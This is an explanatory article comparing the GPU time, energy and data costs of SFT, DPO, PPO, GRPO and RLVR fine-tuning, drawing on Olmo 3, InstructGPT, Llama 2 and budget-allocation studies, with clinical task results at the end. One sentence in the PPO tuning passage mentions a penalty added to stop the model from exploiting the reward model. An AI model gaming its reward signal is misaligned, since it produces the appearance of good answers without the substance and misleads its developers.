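The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at 16 bits each. An H100 can read a little over 3,000 GB per second from memory, so reading the weights to generate one token takes about 5 milliseconds, and generating a 400-token answer takes about 2 seconds. The same GPU could process a finished answer of that length in about 16 milliseconds, even though the number of operations is the same.

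Generating many answers at once recovers much of this loss, because each fetch of the weights serves all of them. But some answers are much longer than others, and the short ones leave their places in the batch empty when they end. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, filled each empty place with a new prompt as soon as an answer ended. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimate in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that this prevented 54% waste. Even so, the GPUs that updated the weights sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers. Olmo 3's RL stage used RLVR, but RLHF with PPO generates its answers in the same way.

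### Measured times on 7-billion-parameter models

Yao and colleagues timed several methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using LoRA and A100s, the generation of GPU before the H100. One pass of SFT over 10,000 demonstrations took 1.5 GPU-hours, and one pass of DPO over 10,000 pairs took 2.0. DPO took 1.3 times as long, well below the 2.7 times calculated from the operation count.

LoRA doesn't explain the difference. It avoids computing gradients for the frozen weights, so training on a token takes about 4 operations per parameter instead of 6, but reading a token still takes 2. By that count, DPO should take three times as long as SFT. More likely, much of the time in these short runs went to things the formula ignores, such as loading the model, padding short texts to equal length and leaving the GPU partly idle. ORPO and SimPO, which have no reference model, also took 2.0 hours, so the reference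 model's share of the time must have been small.

Yao and colleagues also ran REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic, on 10,000 prompts with a small reward model. The run took 6.5 GPU-hours, more than four times as many as SFT. Scoring the answers took 2.5 of those GPU-hours.

The 2.0 hours for DPO do not include the time needed to make the preference pairs. Yao and colleagues' own method shows how much GPU time making new preference data can take. The model generated 54,236 answers, other models scored them, and Yao and colleagues kept the 1,871 on which the scores clearly agreed. Generation took 6.4 GPU-hours, scoring took 6.8, and the training itself, with KTO, took 0.6.

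He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, compared DPO with two forms of RLHF, using another 7-billion-parameter model and a public set of 170,000 comparisons. One was PPO. The other was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to each prompt and uses their average score in place of a critic's estimate. All the runs used the same four H100s:

| Method | Reward model | Language model | Total GPU-hours |
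|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| GRPO | 12.5 | 18.1 | 30.6 |
| PPO | 12.5 | 45.6 | 58.1 |

PPO took about three times as long as DPO. GRPO took longer than DPO only because it required training a reward model, which a team can reuse in later runs. With a suitable reward model already available, GRPO might therefore take about as long as DPO, at least when four answers per prompt are enough, as they were here.

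The extra computing didn't produce better answers. A language model judge preferred the final DPO model's answers to the SFT model's 84.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GRPO and 79.8% for PPO. The totals leave out the SFT stage that preceded all three, so they can't be used to compare SFT with DPO.

### InstructGPT's computing in 2022

OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT show a larger gap between SFT and PPO. Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model and 60 for the PPO stage, about 12 times as much. A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a whole day, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Part of the PPO computation went to training on pretraining text, which OpenAI mixed in to preserve the model's other abilities.

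Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so SFT added 0.13% to the compute and PPO added 1.6%. Even PPO was a small added expense for a company that had already paid for pretraining. The difference between the two methods matters more to a team that downloads an open base model for free, because fine-tuning may then be most of what it spends on computing.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Morrison and colleagues published unusually detailed measurements of the power and time that each stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline used, for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out long reasoning first. At each size, both versions start from the same model, which had already gone through SFT on reasoning examples. Instruct then went through a second round of SFT on ordinary instructions, followed by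 DPO and RLVR.

| Stage | 7B Instruct, GPU-hours | 32B Instruct, GPU-hours | 32B Instruct, energy in kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning, shared with Think | 2,409 | 18,070 | 24,864 |
| SFT on instructions | 167 | 647 | 875 |
| DPO | 225 | 775 | 441 |
| RLVR | 3,777 | 5,706 | 4,343 |

For the 32B model, the final SFT run, on instructions, took 647 GPU-hours, only 17% fewer than the 775 for DPO. SFT used more energy, however, because its GPUs drew 560–660 watts, while DPO's drew only 272–361 watts. The lower power draw suggests that DPO's GPUs spent much of their time waiting. A company that rents GPUs by the hour pays for that time too, so GPU-hours are usually a better guide to its bill than energy use.

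The comparison changes if it includes the earlier SFT on reasoning, which covered about 22 billion tokens. For the 32B model, this stage took 18,070 GPU-hours across two runs with different learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights), and the developers merged the resulting models into one. All the SFT behind the 32B Instruct model took 18,717 GPU-hours, about 24 times as much as its DPO. SFT uses less compute per example, but developers can train on so many long examples that it uses more in total.

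This also makes older estimates of SFT's compute unreliable. Koh and colleagues put SFT at about 0.01% of total training compute for OLMo 2, the previous generation. For Olmo 3 32B Instruct, the two rounds of SFT together used about 1.7% of the GPU-hours in the final runs, mostly on the reasoning examples.

RLVR used the most GPU-hours of any stage after the shared SFT. It took nearly nine times as many as the SFT on instructions for the 32B Instruct model, and nearly 23 times as many for the 7B model. These ratios compare SFT with RL on checked answers, where GPU time depended heavily on answer length. The 32B Think model, whose answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, needed 95,900 GPU-hours of RLVR, about 17 times as many as the Instruct model. RLHF on ordinary chat answers would presumably be closer to the Instruct figure, although it would also have to run a reward model and, with PPO, a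 critic.

### Experiments before the final run

Final runs are only a small part of the total. Developers first try out datasets, settings and methods, and some runs fail. Morrison and colleagues counted this work separately, adding up all the Olmo 3 models:

| Stage | Final runs, GPU-hours | Development, GPU-hours | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
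| RLVR | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 91.8% |

The developers used about 34 GPU-hours on experiments for every GPU-hour of final DPO runs, compared with about 13 for SFT. The DPO ratio is high partly because its final runs were short, but Morrison and colleagues also note that the team evaluated many candidate approaches.

In absolute terms, SFT still used more than four times as much computing as DPO over the whole project. That ratio is a poor guide to how much computing either method would need for a single task, because the Olmo team was developing a new recipe for a general model, and a company that copies an existing recipe can skip most of the experiments. Even so, a budget based on one successful run of either method would probably be too low.

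The team also spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours on another supercomputer generating synthetic data for SFT and DPO and filtering prompts for RLVR. These hours aren't directly comparable with the training hours because the GPUs were of a different type. The published total also doesn't separate SFT data from DPO data. If one needed much more GPU time than the other, including data generation could substantially change the comparison of their total computing.

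### Settings to tune and ways to fail

Part of the experimentation goes into finding workable settings. Srivastava and Aggarwal count five to seven main settings for SFT, including the learning rate, batch size, maximum text length and number of passes through the training data. DPO and similar methods add two to four more, such as $\beta$. PPO often has more than a dozen, and they affect one another. For example, letting the model generate longer or more varied answers helps it find good ones but also makes the rewards noisier and takes more memory.

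Trying many settings can multiply the GPU time a method needs, even when each run is short. He et al. considered six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for DPO. Trying every combination would take 24 runs, or about 450 GPU-hours at 18.7 each. SimPO needs no reference model, but it requires setting both $\beta$ and a margin $\gamma$, and the ranges He et al. list for it allow 120 combinations. A team would rarely try them all, but a simpler loss doesn't necessarily mean less tuning.

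SFT tends to fail by overfitting, where the model learns the training examples too closely and gets worse on new ones. When the data covers a single task, this is easy to detect by testing on held-out examples, which also shows when to stop training. Choosing when to stop is harder with a mixture of tasks. When Koh and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ten datasets together, accuracy peaked after 1.25 passes through the data on a set of algebra word problems and after 2.75 on a set of science questions, so no single stopping point was best for both.

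Removing one dataset shifts the best stopping points of the others, by 0.91 passes on average, so dropping each dataset at its own peak doesn't fully solve the problem either. Koh and colleagues' method goes back to the point where the first dataset peaked, removes that dataset and continues training, repeating this for each dataset. Across six models, it raised average accuracy from 61.9% to 63.7%.

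When He and colleagues let a DPO-trained model move further from its reference, it became steadily better at identifying which of two held-out answers people had preferred, but the quality of the answers it generated rose and then fell. A team that tracks only this accuracy could therefore train for too long without noticing. To catch the decline, the team has to generate answers at several points during training and have people or another model judge them, which adds back some of the generation that DPO was supposed to avoid.

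PPO needed the most intervention. He and colleagues changed a widely used public implementation to keep training stable. They gave one reward per answer instead of one per token, trained the critic alone for 50 steps before updating the language model, and used each batch of answers only once. They also subtracted a point from any answer that didn't end properly, to stop the model from exploiting the reward model. The critic also needs its own learning rate. In *Efficient RLHF* (2023), the critic's rate in PPO with LoRA on Llama 7B was about a tenth of the language model's, and both varied between datasets.

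GRPO avoids some of this work by removing the critic, but it can fail in another way. It learns from differences between the scores of several answers to the same prompt, so if all the answers get the same score, it learns nothing from that prompt and the computation used to generate them is wasted.

### Hosted fine-tuning

A team can avoid much of the hardware work by using a hosted fine-tuning service. The team uploads a file of demonstrations or preference pairs, and the provider runs the training on its own GPUs. These services commonly charge per training token, which makes a quote for SFT easy to check. The 10,000 demonstrations in the earlier example contain 5 million tokens, so three passes over them would make 15 million billable tokens.

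If a provider counts the prompt once with each answer, 10,000 DPO pairs contain 10 million tokens, so DPO costs twice as much as SFT per pass even at the same price per token. A provider that also charges for the reference model's work might set a higher price per token. Based on the operation count, a price one-third higher would cover that work and bring the total to 2.7 times that of SFT.

Customers of a hosted service still need repeated runs to choose the number of passes and, for DPO, a value of $\beta$, and they pay for each run. They also have to test the resulting model, which for open-ended answers requires a person or an automated judge.

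## The price of training data and how to divide a fixed budget

Getting an example usually costs far more than training on it. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the GPU cost of one example at between $0.00002, for SFT of a 1-billion-parameter model, and $0.0003, for DPO of an 8-billion-parameter one. People typically charge from ten cents to a dollar or more to write or judge an example. A team that tunes a model of these sizes on human data therefore spends most of its money on people, and it has to decide how to divide their time between writing answers and comparing them.

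### Writing an answer and judging two

Comparing two answers is usually quicker than writing one. At $20 an hour, an answer that takes 15 minutes to write costs $5, while a comparison that takes two minutes costs $0.67. The gap varies by task. Picking the right category for a customer complaint takes a few seconds, so comparing saves no time, and checking two long legal memos for mistakes could take nearly as long as drafting one.

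*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the best recent figures for human comparisons. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The slow pairs presumably needed research, since annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Some coauthors also labeled pairs without pay, so a company that hires all its annotators might pay more.

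Prices for written answers are harder to find. Raghavendra and colleagues use $0.50–1.00 per demonstration, from *Dynabench* (Kiela and colleagues, 2021), and $0.67 per comparison, which Lee and colleagues paid for human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). *Dynabench* is about building benchmarks, where examples tend to be short, so its price is probably too low for a careful answer of several paragraphs and certainly too low for one written by a doctor or lawyer.

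For classification, the label is the whole answer, and it can be very cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Human labels cost $0.083 per comment, and GPT-5.2 labels cost $0.001. Small classifiers trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. This worked only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two yes-or-no questions as the crowdworkers instead of making a single overall judgment, and testing still required human labels.

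Language models can also write and judge longer answers. In February 2025, GPT-4o cost Raghavendra and colleagues $0.0023 per mathematics demonstration and $0.0011 per preference pair. The price per pair appears to cover only GPT-4o's scoring, because a small open model wrote the answers.

When a model does the work, judging answers can cost more than writing them. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to write about 105,000 conversations, each ending in two possible answers, for $15.56. Judging the pairs cost $1,052.67, because a model four times as large voted 32 times on each one to reduce noise. Even a single vote would have cost about $0.0003 per pair, twice as much as writing the conversation and both answers.

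| Example | Made by | Price each | Date of price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short written example | People | $0.50–1.00 | 2021 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Preference pair from crowdworkers | People | $1.30–1.55 | 2022 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Preference judgment | People | $0.67 | 2024 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Preference judgment, trained annotators | People | $0.10–0.70 | 2025 | Liu and colleagues |
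| Yes-or-no label | People | $0.083 | 2026 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no label | GPT-5.2 | $0.001 | 2026 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Mathematics demonstration | GPT-4o | $0.0023 | 2025 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Mathematics pair, scoring only | GPT-4o | $0.0011 | 2025 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Chat pair | Open models | $0.010 | 2026 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Summary pair | Open models | $0.019 | 2026 | Banerjee and colleagues |

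These prices cover different kinds of work, so they can only be compared roughly. Human examples cost tens to hundreds of times as much as machine-made ones. The price difference between a demonstration and a preference pair from the same source is much smaller, perhaps a factor of two for short answers.

### Human and machine data for the same money

Because these prices differ so much, choosing between human and machine data may matter more than choosing between demonstrations and pairs. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two sources at equal cost. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO on the pairs. A language model judged the results against reference answers. They estimated that each human pair cost $1.30, so $400 bought 307 human pairs or about 39,000 synthetic chat pairs.

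At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more added little and sometimes made results worse. On helpfulness, human data matched synthetic data only at $13,000, where it exceeded the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarization, it never matched synthetic data. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a little human summarization data was worse than none. The untrained model beat the reference summary 41% of the time, compared with 20% after training on 230 human pairs and 52% after training on 10,000.

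A language model judge may favor text that reads like a language model's. To check for this, the researchers labeled 50 comparisons per task themselves, and the judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. But the two labelers agreed only 60% of the time on summaries, so the check is weak for summarization, the task where human data did worst.

Splitting the money between human and synthetic data didn't help either. With $13,000, mixtures of the two brought Llama 3.1 8B to a win rate of 52–56% on summarization, below human data alone (59%) and the best synthetic run (72%). Liu and colleagues combined the two more effectively by showing their language model annotators similar pairs that people had already labeled. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on the resulting data averaged 83 across several benchmarks, compared with about 74 when the language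 models worked without human examples.

Liu and colleagues also give a sample budget of $50,000, assuming $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a machine label guided by human ones, and $0.01 for automatically filtering an existing pair. Their plan goes over this budget, because the 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided machine labels already cost $50,000, and the several million filtered pairs they also list would cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

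### Data that already exists

An organization may already own demonstrations other than a support department's old replies. A publisher has articles and their summaries, and an insurer has claims that staff have sorted into categories. If the old answers are good enough to imitate, no new annotation is needed, and the cost of SFT data is that of extracting the records, removing private information and discarding the bad examples.

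Ready-made comparisons are rarer, because most records keep only the final answer. A company that stores both a draft and its corrected version has something close to a preference pair. Votes are another source, but they can be misleading. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs Reddit comments on the same post and treats one as preferred if it got a higher score despite appearing later. Banerjee and colleagues found that training on this data made all three of their models worse at giving helpful answers. They suggest that humor and visibility also raise Reddit scores, and that forum comments don't sound much like an assistant. The difference in style would affect SFT too, so free data of either kind needs checking before use.

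### How the Llama 2 team reassigned its annotators

Meta changed what it paid annotators to do while developing Llama 2, a family of open models released in 2023. The team first tried public instruction data, found much of it poor, and had annotators write better demonstrations. It stopped after collecting 27,540. By then, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones in a sample of 180 that the researchers checked, so paying for more demonstrations of that quality no longer seemed worthwhile.

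The team moved most of its annotation effort to comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from Llama models, chose the better one and marked how much better it was. Meta collected more than a million comparisons this way. The researchers had two further reasons for preferring comparisons. Annotators differ a lot in how they write, and SFT learns from the weak writers as well as the strong ones. People can also recognize an answer better than any they could write, so comparisons can in principle train a model to write better than its annotators.

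This history supports doing SFT first and then switching, but it doesn't show the best way to divide the budget. Meta had enough money to buy large amounts of both kinds of data, and it didn't train a second model with the same budget spent differently.

### Why pairs need a model that can already do the task

Llama 2's annotators could compare answers because SFT had already produced a model worth comparing. Starting from a weak model makes useful pairs expensive. Suppose a model solves a fraction $p$ of some mathematics problems, and annotators compare two of its answers to each problem. The chance that one answer is right and the other is wrong is

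$$2p(1-p)$$

If the model is right 5% of the time, only 9.5% of pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer, so a team needs about 10,500 pairs to get 1,000 useful ones. At $0.67 per pair, that costs about $7,000. If SFT first raises the model's accuracy to 50%, half the pairs are useful, and getting 1,000 useful pairs costs $1,340. The saving could pay for several thousand short demonstrations. Above 50% accuracy, the useful fraction falls because more pairs contain two correct answers.

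Another model can supply the answers, but that model has usually been through SFT too. Banerjee and colleagues used a public SFT model to write their synthetic pairs. Raghavendra and colleagues made their mathematics pairs with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that they had first fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations. The price of a pair doesn't include this earlier training. The training adds no cost if a suitable model is free to download, but for a specialized task the team may have to buy the demonstrations.

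### Olmo 3 and pairs without a judge

Olmo 3 used Delta Learning, which also removes the cost of judging. Olmo 3 assumed that Qwen3 32B's answer to each prompt was better than Qwen3 0.6B's. The dataset for the Think models used 200,000 prompts. Olmo 3 filtered only the chosen answers, since a bad rejected answer may just make the contrast clearer.

The usual method has a language model rank answers from many models, but few open models wrote out their reasoning at the time, so model size replaced the judge. Leaving out the judge also saves money. In Banerjee and colleagues' chat dataset, judging made up more than 98% of the cost. The saving would be smaller for reasoning models, whose long answers cost more to generate. At the price Banerjee and colleagues paid for Qwen3 32B, a chosen answer of 10,000 tokens costs about $0.006.

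*Olmo 3* (2025) directly compares SFT and DPO on this data. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered its score on every benchmark, bringing the average down to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9, although the score for following precise instructions fell by 4.5 points. The developers suspect that the chosen answers were weaker than the ones the model had already imitated, and so were no longer useful as demonstrations.

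The result shows that preference pairs can still help after demonstrations from the same source have stopped helping. Olmo 3's main SFT stage had already used about 2.3 million examples, so the result doesn't justify skipping SFT.

The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). The paper's best dataset of this kind paired answers from two fairly weak models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The researchers read through the pairs and found mathematics and programming questions that only the larger model had answered correctly, and factual questions that it had answered in more detail.

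Other researchers have had less success. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started with a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B whose answers were written by many models and judged by a language model. DPO on this dataset raised the model's average score by 4.80 points. They then rewrote all the answers using just two models at a time, always labelling the larger model's answer as the preferred one. Averaged over several such pairs, the score fell by 0.14 points.

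Their explanation is that any two models differ in style as well as quality. If the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one uses it in a fraction $p_r$, someone who looks only at that feature can guess the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of the larger model's answers and 30% of the smaller one's contain bullet points, then choosing the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, picks the larger model's answer 75% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss by teaching the model to use bullet points instead of giving better answers, and a larger dataset from the same two models doesn't remove this shortcut. Using more than two models helped somewhat, even without a judge.

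A single pair of models can work in some cases, as it did for Olmo 3. Its two models differed unusually widely in quality, with average scores of 83.2 for the larger and 35.1 for the smaller, and this may have outweighed their differences in style. But Curci and colleagues also tried Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B, so the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation. A team that wants to save on judging is probably better off using several pairs of models and testing the result against a small judged dataset.

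### The fixed-budget study

In February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues directly tested how to divide a given budget between demonstrations and preference pairs. They compared SFT with preference tuning by DPO in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on Llama and Qwen base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated part of the work with KTO.

Each run had a budget of between 100 and 20,000 examples for one task. SFT used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of them, and DPO used the rest. For example, with 10,000 examples and 25% for SFT, the model trained first on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 preference pairs. Both stages used LoRA and made two passes over their data.

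| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit posts with their summaries | OpenAI's human comparisons | How often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the reference |
| Helpfulness | The best-rated answer to each prompt | The best- and worst-rated answers | How often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the reference |
| Instruction following | Synthetic answers | Synthetic pairs | Accuracy on IFEval, a test with checkable instructions |
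| School mathematics | Correct GPT-4o solutions | A fine-tuned Llama model's answers, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on the problems of GSM8K |

SFT alone did best below about 1,000 examples. With more data, SFT followed by DPO did better, usually best when most of the examples went to DPO. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75%. In mathematics, though, even the best division was only modestly better than SFT alone.

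The training settings may explain part of SFT's advantage at small budgets. DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's, and each update used 16 examples. A budget of 500 examples with a 25% SFT share leaves 375 pairs for DPO, or about 47 small updates over two passes, which can hardly change the model much. Smaller batches or more passes might have made DPO more useful there. Starting with SFT still makes sense for a small team, because it worked without such adjustments.

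### The cold start in mathematics

Using every example for DPO worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The smaller base models improved little or not at all on any task. With large numbers of pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model got better at summarizing and following instructions, but its gains in mathematics stayed modest. This is the cold-start problem, and a little SFT was enough to fix it. With 10,000 examples in total, using 1,000 as SFT demonstrations greatly improved the final accuracy. Raghavendra and colleagues report gains of 15–20% from such small SFT shares on tests like GSM8K. Instruction following improved more gradually as the SFT share grew, and KTO showed the same pattern as DPO.

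To find out what the demonstrations had changed, the researchers read 50 responses to GSM8K problems from each of several models. They recorded whether each response reached the correct answer, showed any step-by-step reasoning, and followed the exact format the prompt asked for. The base model often gave an answer without reasoning. DPO alone produced more reasoning, but it didn't teach the format or improve accuracy much. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference pairs did far better on both format and accuracy.

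In one of the problems, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104.

| Training | Answer to the boots problem | Average length of 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200, with no reasoning | 289 characters |
| 1,000 demonstrations | $94, in the right format, after subtracting the $5 instead of adding it | 426 characters |
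| 10,000 pairs | None; it repeats the same line about "38 + 0" | 568 characters |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | $104, in the right format | 446 characters |

The training answers averaged 457 characters. DPO alone made the model's answers too long, but using both stages brought them close to the intended length.

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the cold start to DPO keeping the model close to its reference, which here was a base model that rarely reasoned in steps. After a little SFT, the reference already reasons in steps, and DPO can make those steps more accurate.

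The way the study made its pairs probably contributed too. Both answers in a mathematics pair came from a model that had already learned the format from 1,000 demonstrations, so most pairs must have had similar formatting on both sides. DPO learns almost nothing about a format that both answers share. If this did contribute to the cold start, pairs that contrast a bare answer with a worked solution might reduce it, although the study didn't test this.

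### When demonstrations and pairs differ in price

The main results assume that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues also redrew the curves for mathematics and instruction following at other prices, by recalculating the cost of each run without any new training. At GPT-4o's prices, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a pair. They also simulated cases where it cost 10, 5, 1 or 0.2 times as much.

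With a $10 budget, $0.001 per pair and $0.005 per demonstration, a team can buy 10,000 pairs or 2,000 demonstrations. Pairs become more attractive as this price gap widens. Under most of the simulated prices, the best plan was to buy some demonstrations first and spend most of the remaining money on pairs. Spending heavily on SFT made sense only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than pairs.

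This conclusion depends on pairs being available at the stated price. The 1,000 demonstrations behind the mathematics pairs cost about $2.30 from GPT-4o, little enough to ignore. If people wrote them at $1.00 each, they would cost $1,000, and a team with no other source of usable answers should add that to the price of its pairs.

The comparison of data and computing costs also contains an error. Raghavendra and colleagues report a training cost of about $0.00001 per example, but a GPU that costs $1.75 an hour and processes 10,000 examples an hour costs $0.000175 per example, over 17 times as much. Their conclusion still holds for human data, which at $0.50 per example costs nearly 3,000 times as much as the training. The difference is much smaller for machine-made data. A GPT-4o pair at $0.0011 costs only about six times as much as one training run on it, so trying six settings would cost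 about as much as the data.

### How well the results hold up

GPT-4o judged the answers for summarization and helpfulness, so those results could partly reflect its biases. The mathematics and IFEval scores, which include the clearest evidence for the cold start, don't depend on its judgments. Every preference method in the study used a fixed set of answers. RLHF with PPO, which generates new answers during training, might make better use of the same comparisons or need a different amount of SFT first. All the runs also used LoRA on models below 10 billion parameters.

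Wang and colleagues repeated and extended the experiments in September 2026. They used the same four tasks, added newer Qwen models and one with 14 billion parameters, and tested budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They compared SFT with DPO and, separately, with GRPO, which used programmatic checks or a reward model's scores instead of preference pairs.

Instead of looking for the single best division, they asked which divisions come close to it. If $P(r)$ is the score with a fraction $r$ of the examples given to SFT, a division counts as near-optimal when

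$$P(r) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,\max_{r'} P(r')$$

With $\epsilon$ at 10%, the near-optimal budget divisions for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models covered 55–75% of the possible range on most tasks. On this measure, a team has a lot of freedom in dividing its budget. But 10% is a generous allowance. If the best division solves 80% of the problems, one that solves 72% still counts as near-optimal, and many teams would mind losing those eight percentage points.

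If the learning curve is nearly flat between 5,000 and 20,000 examples, the finding can be reconciled with the earlier result that a good division of 5,000 matched a poor division of 20,000. Quadrupling the data would then add only a few points, and a better division could add as much.

The range of good divisions generally became wider for larger models, partly because a 10% allowance is more points when the score is higher. When Wang and colleagues used the same allowance in points for every size, the range no longer widened for Llama in mathematics. Some tasks also had little room for improvement. On helpfulness, training raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score only from about 2.0 to 2.3 on the reward model's scale, so any division would look good.

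Results below 5,000 examples were noisy, and the ranking of the budget splits changed from one budget size to the next. Wang and colleagues left those budgets out of their main analysis, so the rule that SFT performs best below 1,000 examples is still supported mainly by the original study. The replication also isn't fully independent, because it used the same mathematics data, including pairs from the model that had already learned the format.

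Varying the price gave similar results. As demonstrations went from the same price as pairs to ten times the price, more divisions of the budget performed close to the best one. This comparison excludes DPO without any SFT, which consistently did worse. When the budget was measured in GPU time instead of data costs, each pair used more of it than a demonstration did, and fewer divisions came close to the best. For the 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics, only one of the tested divisions came within 10% of the best.

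Since the best division varies by task, Wang and colleagues recommend finding it on a small model. A team trains the smallest model in the same family with all five SFT shares, then uses the middle of the range that scores within 5–10% of the best for the larger model. In their tests, this division was near-optimal 94.3% of the time with a 5% allowance. On Llama and helpfulness, the small-model trials led to near-optimal shares 95% of the time, while dividing the examples equally worked only 20% of the time. Five trial runs on a 1-billion-parameter model, with 10,000 examples each, cost about $2.10, the same as one run on an 8-billion-parameter model. However, the small model needs enough data to train on, so a team can't use this method to divide its budget before it has bought any examples.

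### Dividing $10,000

Suppose a team has $10,000 for human data, with demonstrations at $1.00 each and pairs at $0.67.

| Share of the money for SFT | Demonstrations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 75% | 7,500 | 3,731 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 7,462 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 11,194 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 13,432 |
| 0% | 0 | 14,925 |

The fixed-budget study supports spending 10–25% of the budget on demonstrations. The team can buy 1,000 demonstrations, train on them and read some of the model's answers before settling on a figure. If the answers are mostly usable, as they were for Llama 2, annotators can begin comparing them. If not, the team can spend another $1,500 on demonstrations, which brings their share to 25% and leaves $7,500 for preference pairs.

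The plan changes if the answers require expertise. At $5 per demonstration, 25% of the budget buys only 500, and 1,000 would take half of it. The team could try a few hundred very good ones first, since small curated sets such as LIMA, which has 1,000 examples, have worked well. With a budget of only $500 and demonstrations at $1.00, the team can buy fewer than 1,000 examples of either kind, and SFT alone is the safer choice. If the team already has thousands of good answers, it can run SFT on those and, if SFT alone isn't good enough, spend the full $10,000 on comparisons.

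When a model generates the data, the split between demonstrations and preference pairs hardly affects the budget. At GPT-4o's February 2025 prices, 20,000 demonstrations cost $46 and 20,000 pairs cost $22, so a team can buy the largest dataset in the study in both forms and try every split. The team could then spend most of the $10,000 on people to check the generated answers and judge the finished model.

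## Results on single tasks

A team that needs a model for one task can run SFT, test the model, and then check whether preference tuning improves it. The results vary by type of task. A message to be classified has one right label, but a summary can be good in many ways, and readers can often say only which of two they prefer.

### Four clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, tested both methods on four kinds of clinical tasks. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so a cold start was unlikely. For each task they ran SFT with several settings, kept the model that did best on a development set, and started DPO from it. The SFT demonstrations also served as the chosen answers in the preference pairs.

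The classification task was to tell whether a passage described a urinary tract infection. An explicit rule required the patient to have both pyuria (white blood cells in the urine) and urinary symptoms. GPT-4 wrote the passages, three physicians corrected and varied them, and 300 passages went into training.

For triage, one physician labeled real messages from patients of Stanford's clinics by whether the message was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. The criteria for this task left more to judgment. Training used 1,300 messages.

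The clinical reasoning task used medical board exam questions with the answer options removed. The training set had 4,095 questions, and at least two physicians graded each test answer. For DPO, the rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random from the original question.

The last task was to summarize a hospital discharge note in two or three sentences. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries for 4,500 synthetic notes, and a Llama 2 model wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 also graded the results from 1 to 5.

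Most of the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds). A perfect F1 is 1. Each cell gives the score before training, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO:

| Task | Measure | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection or not | F1 | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Who should reply | F1 | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
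| Urgent or not | F1 | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Clinical reasoning | Accuracy | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summaries | Grade out of 5 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |

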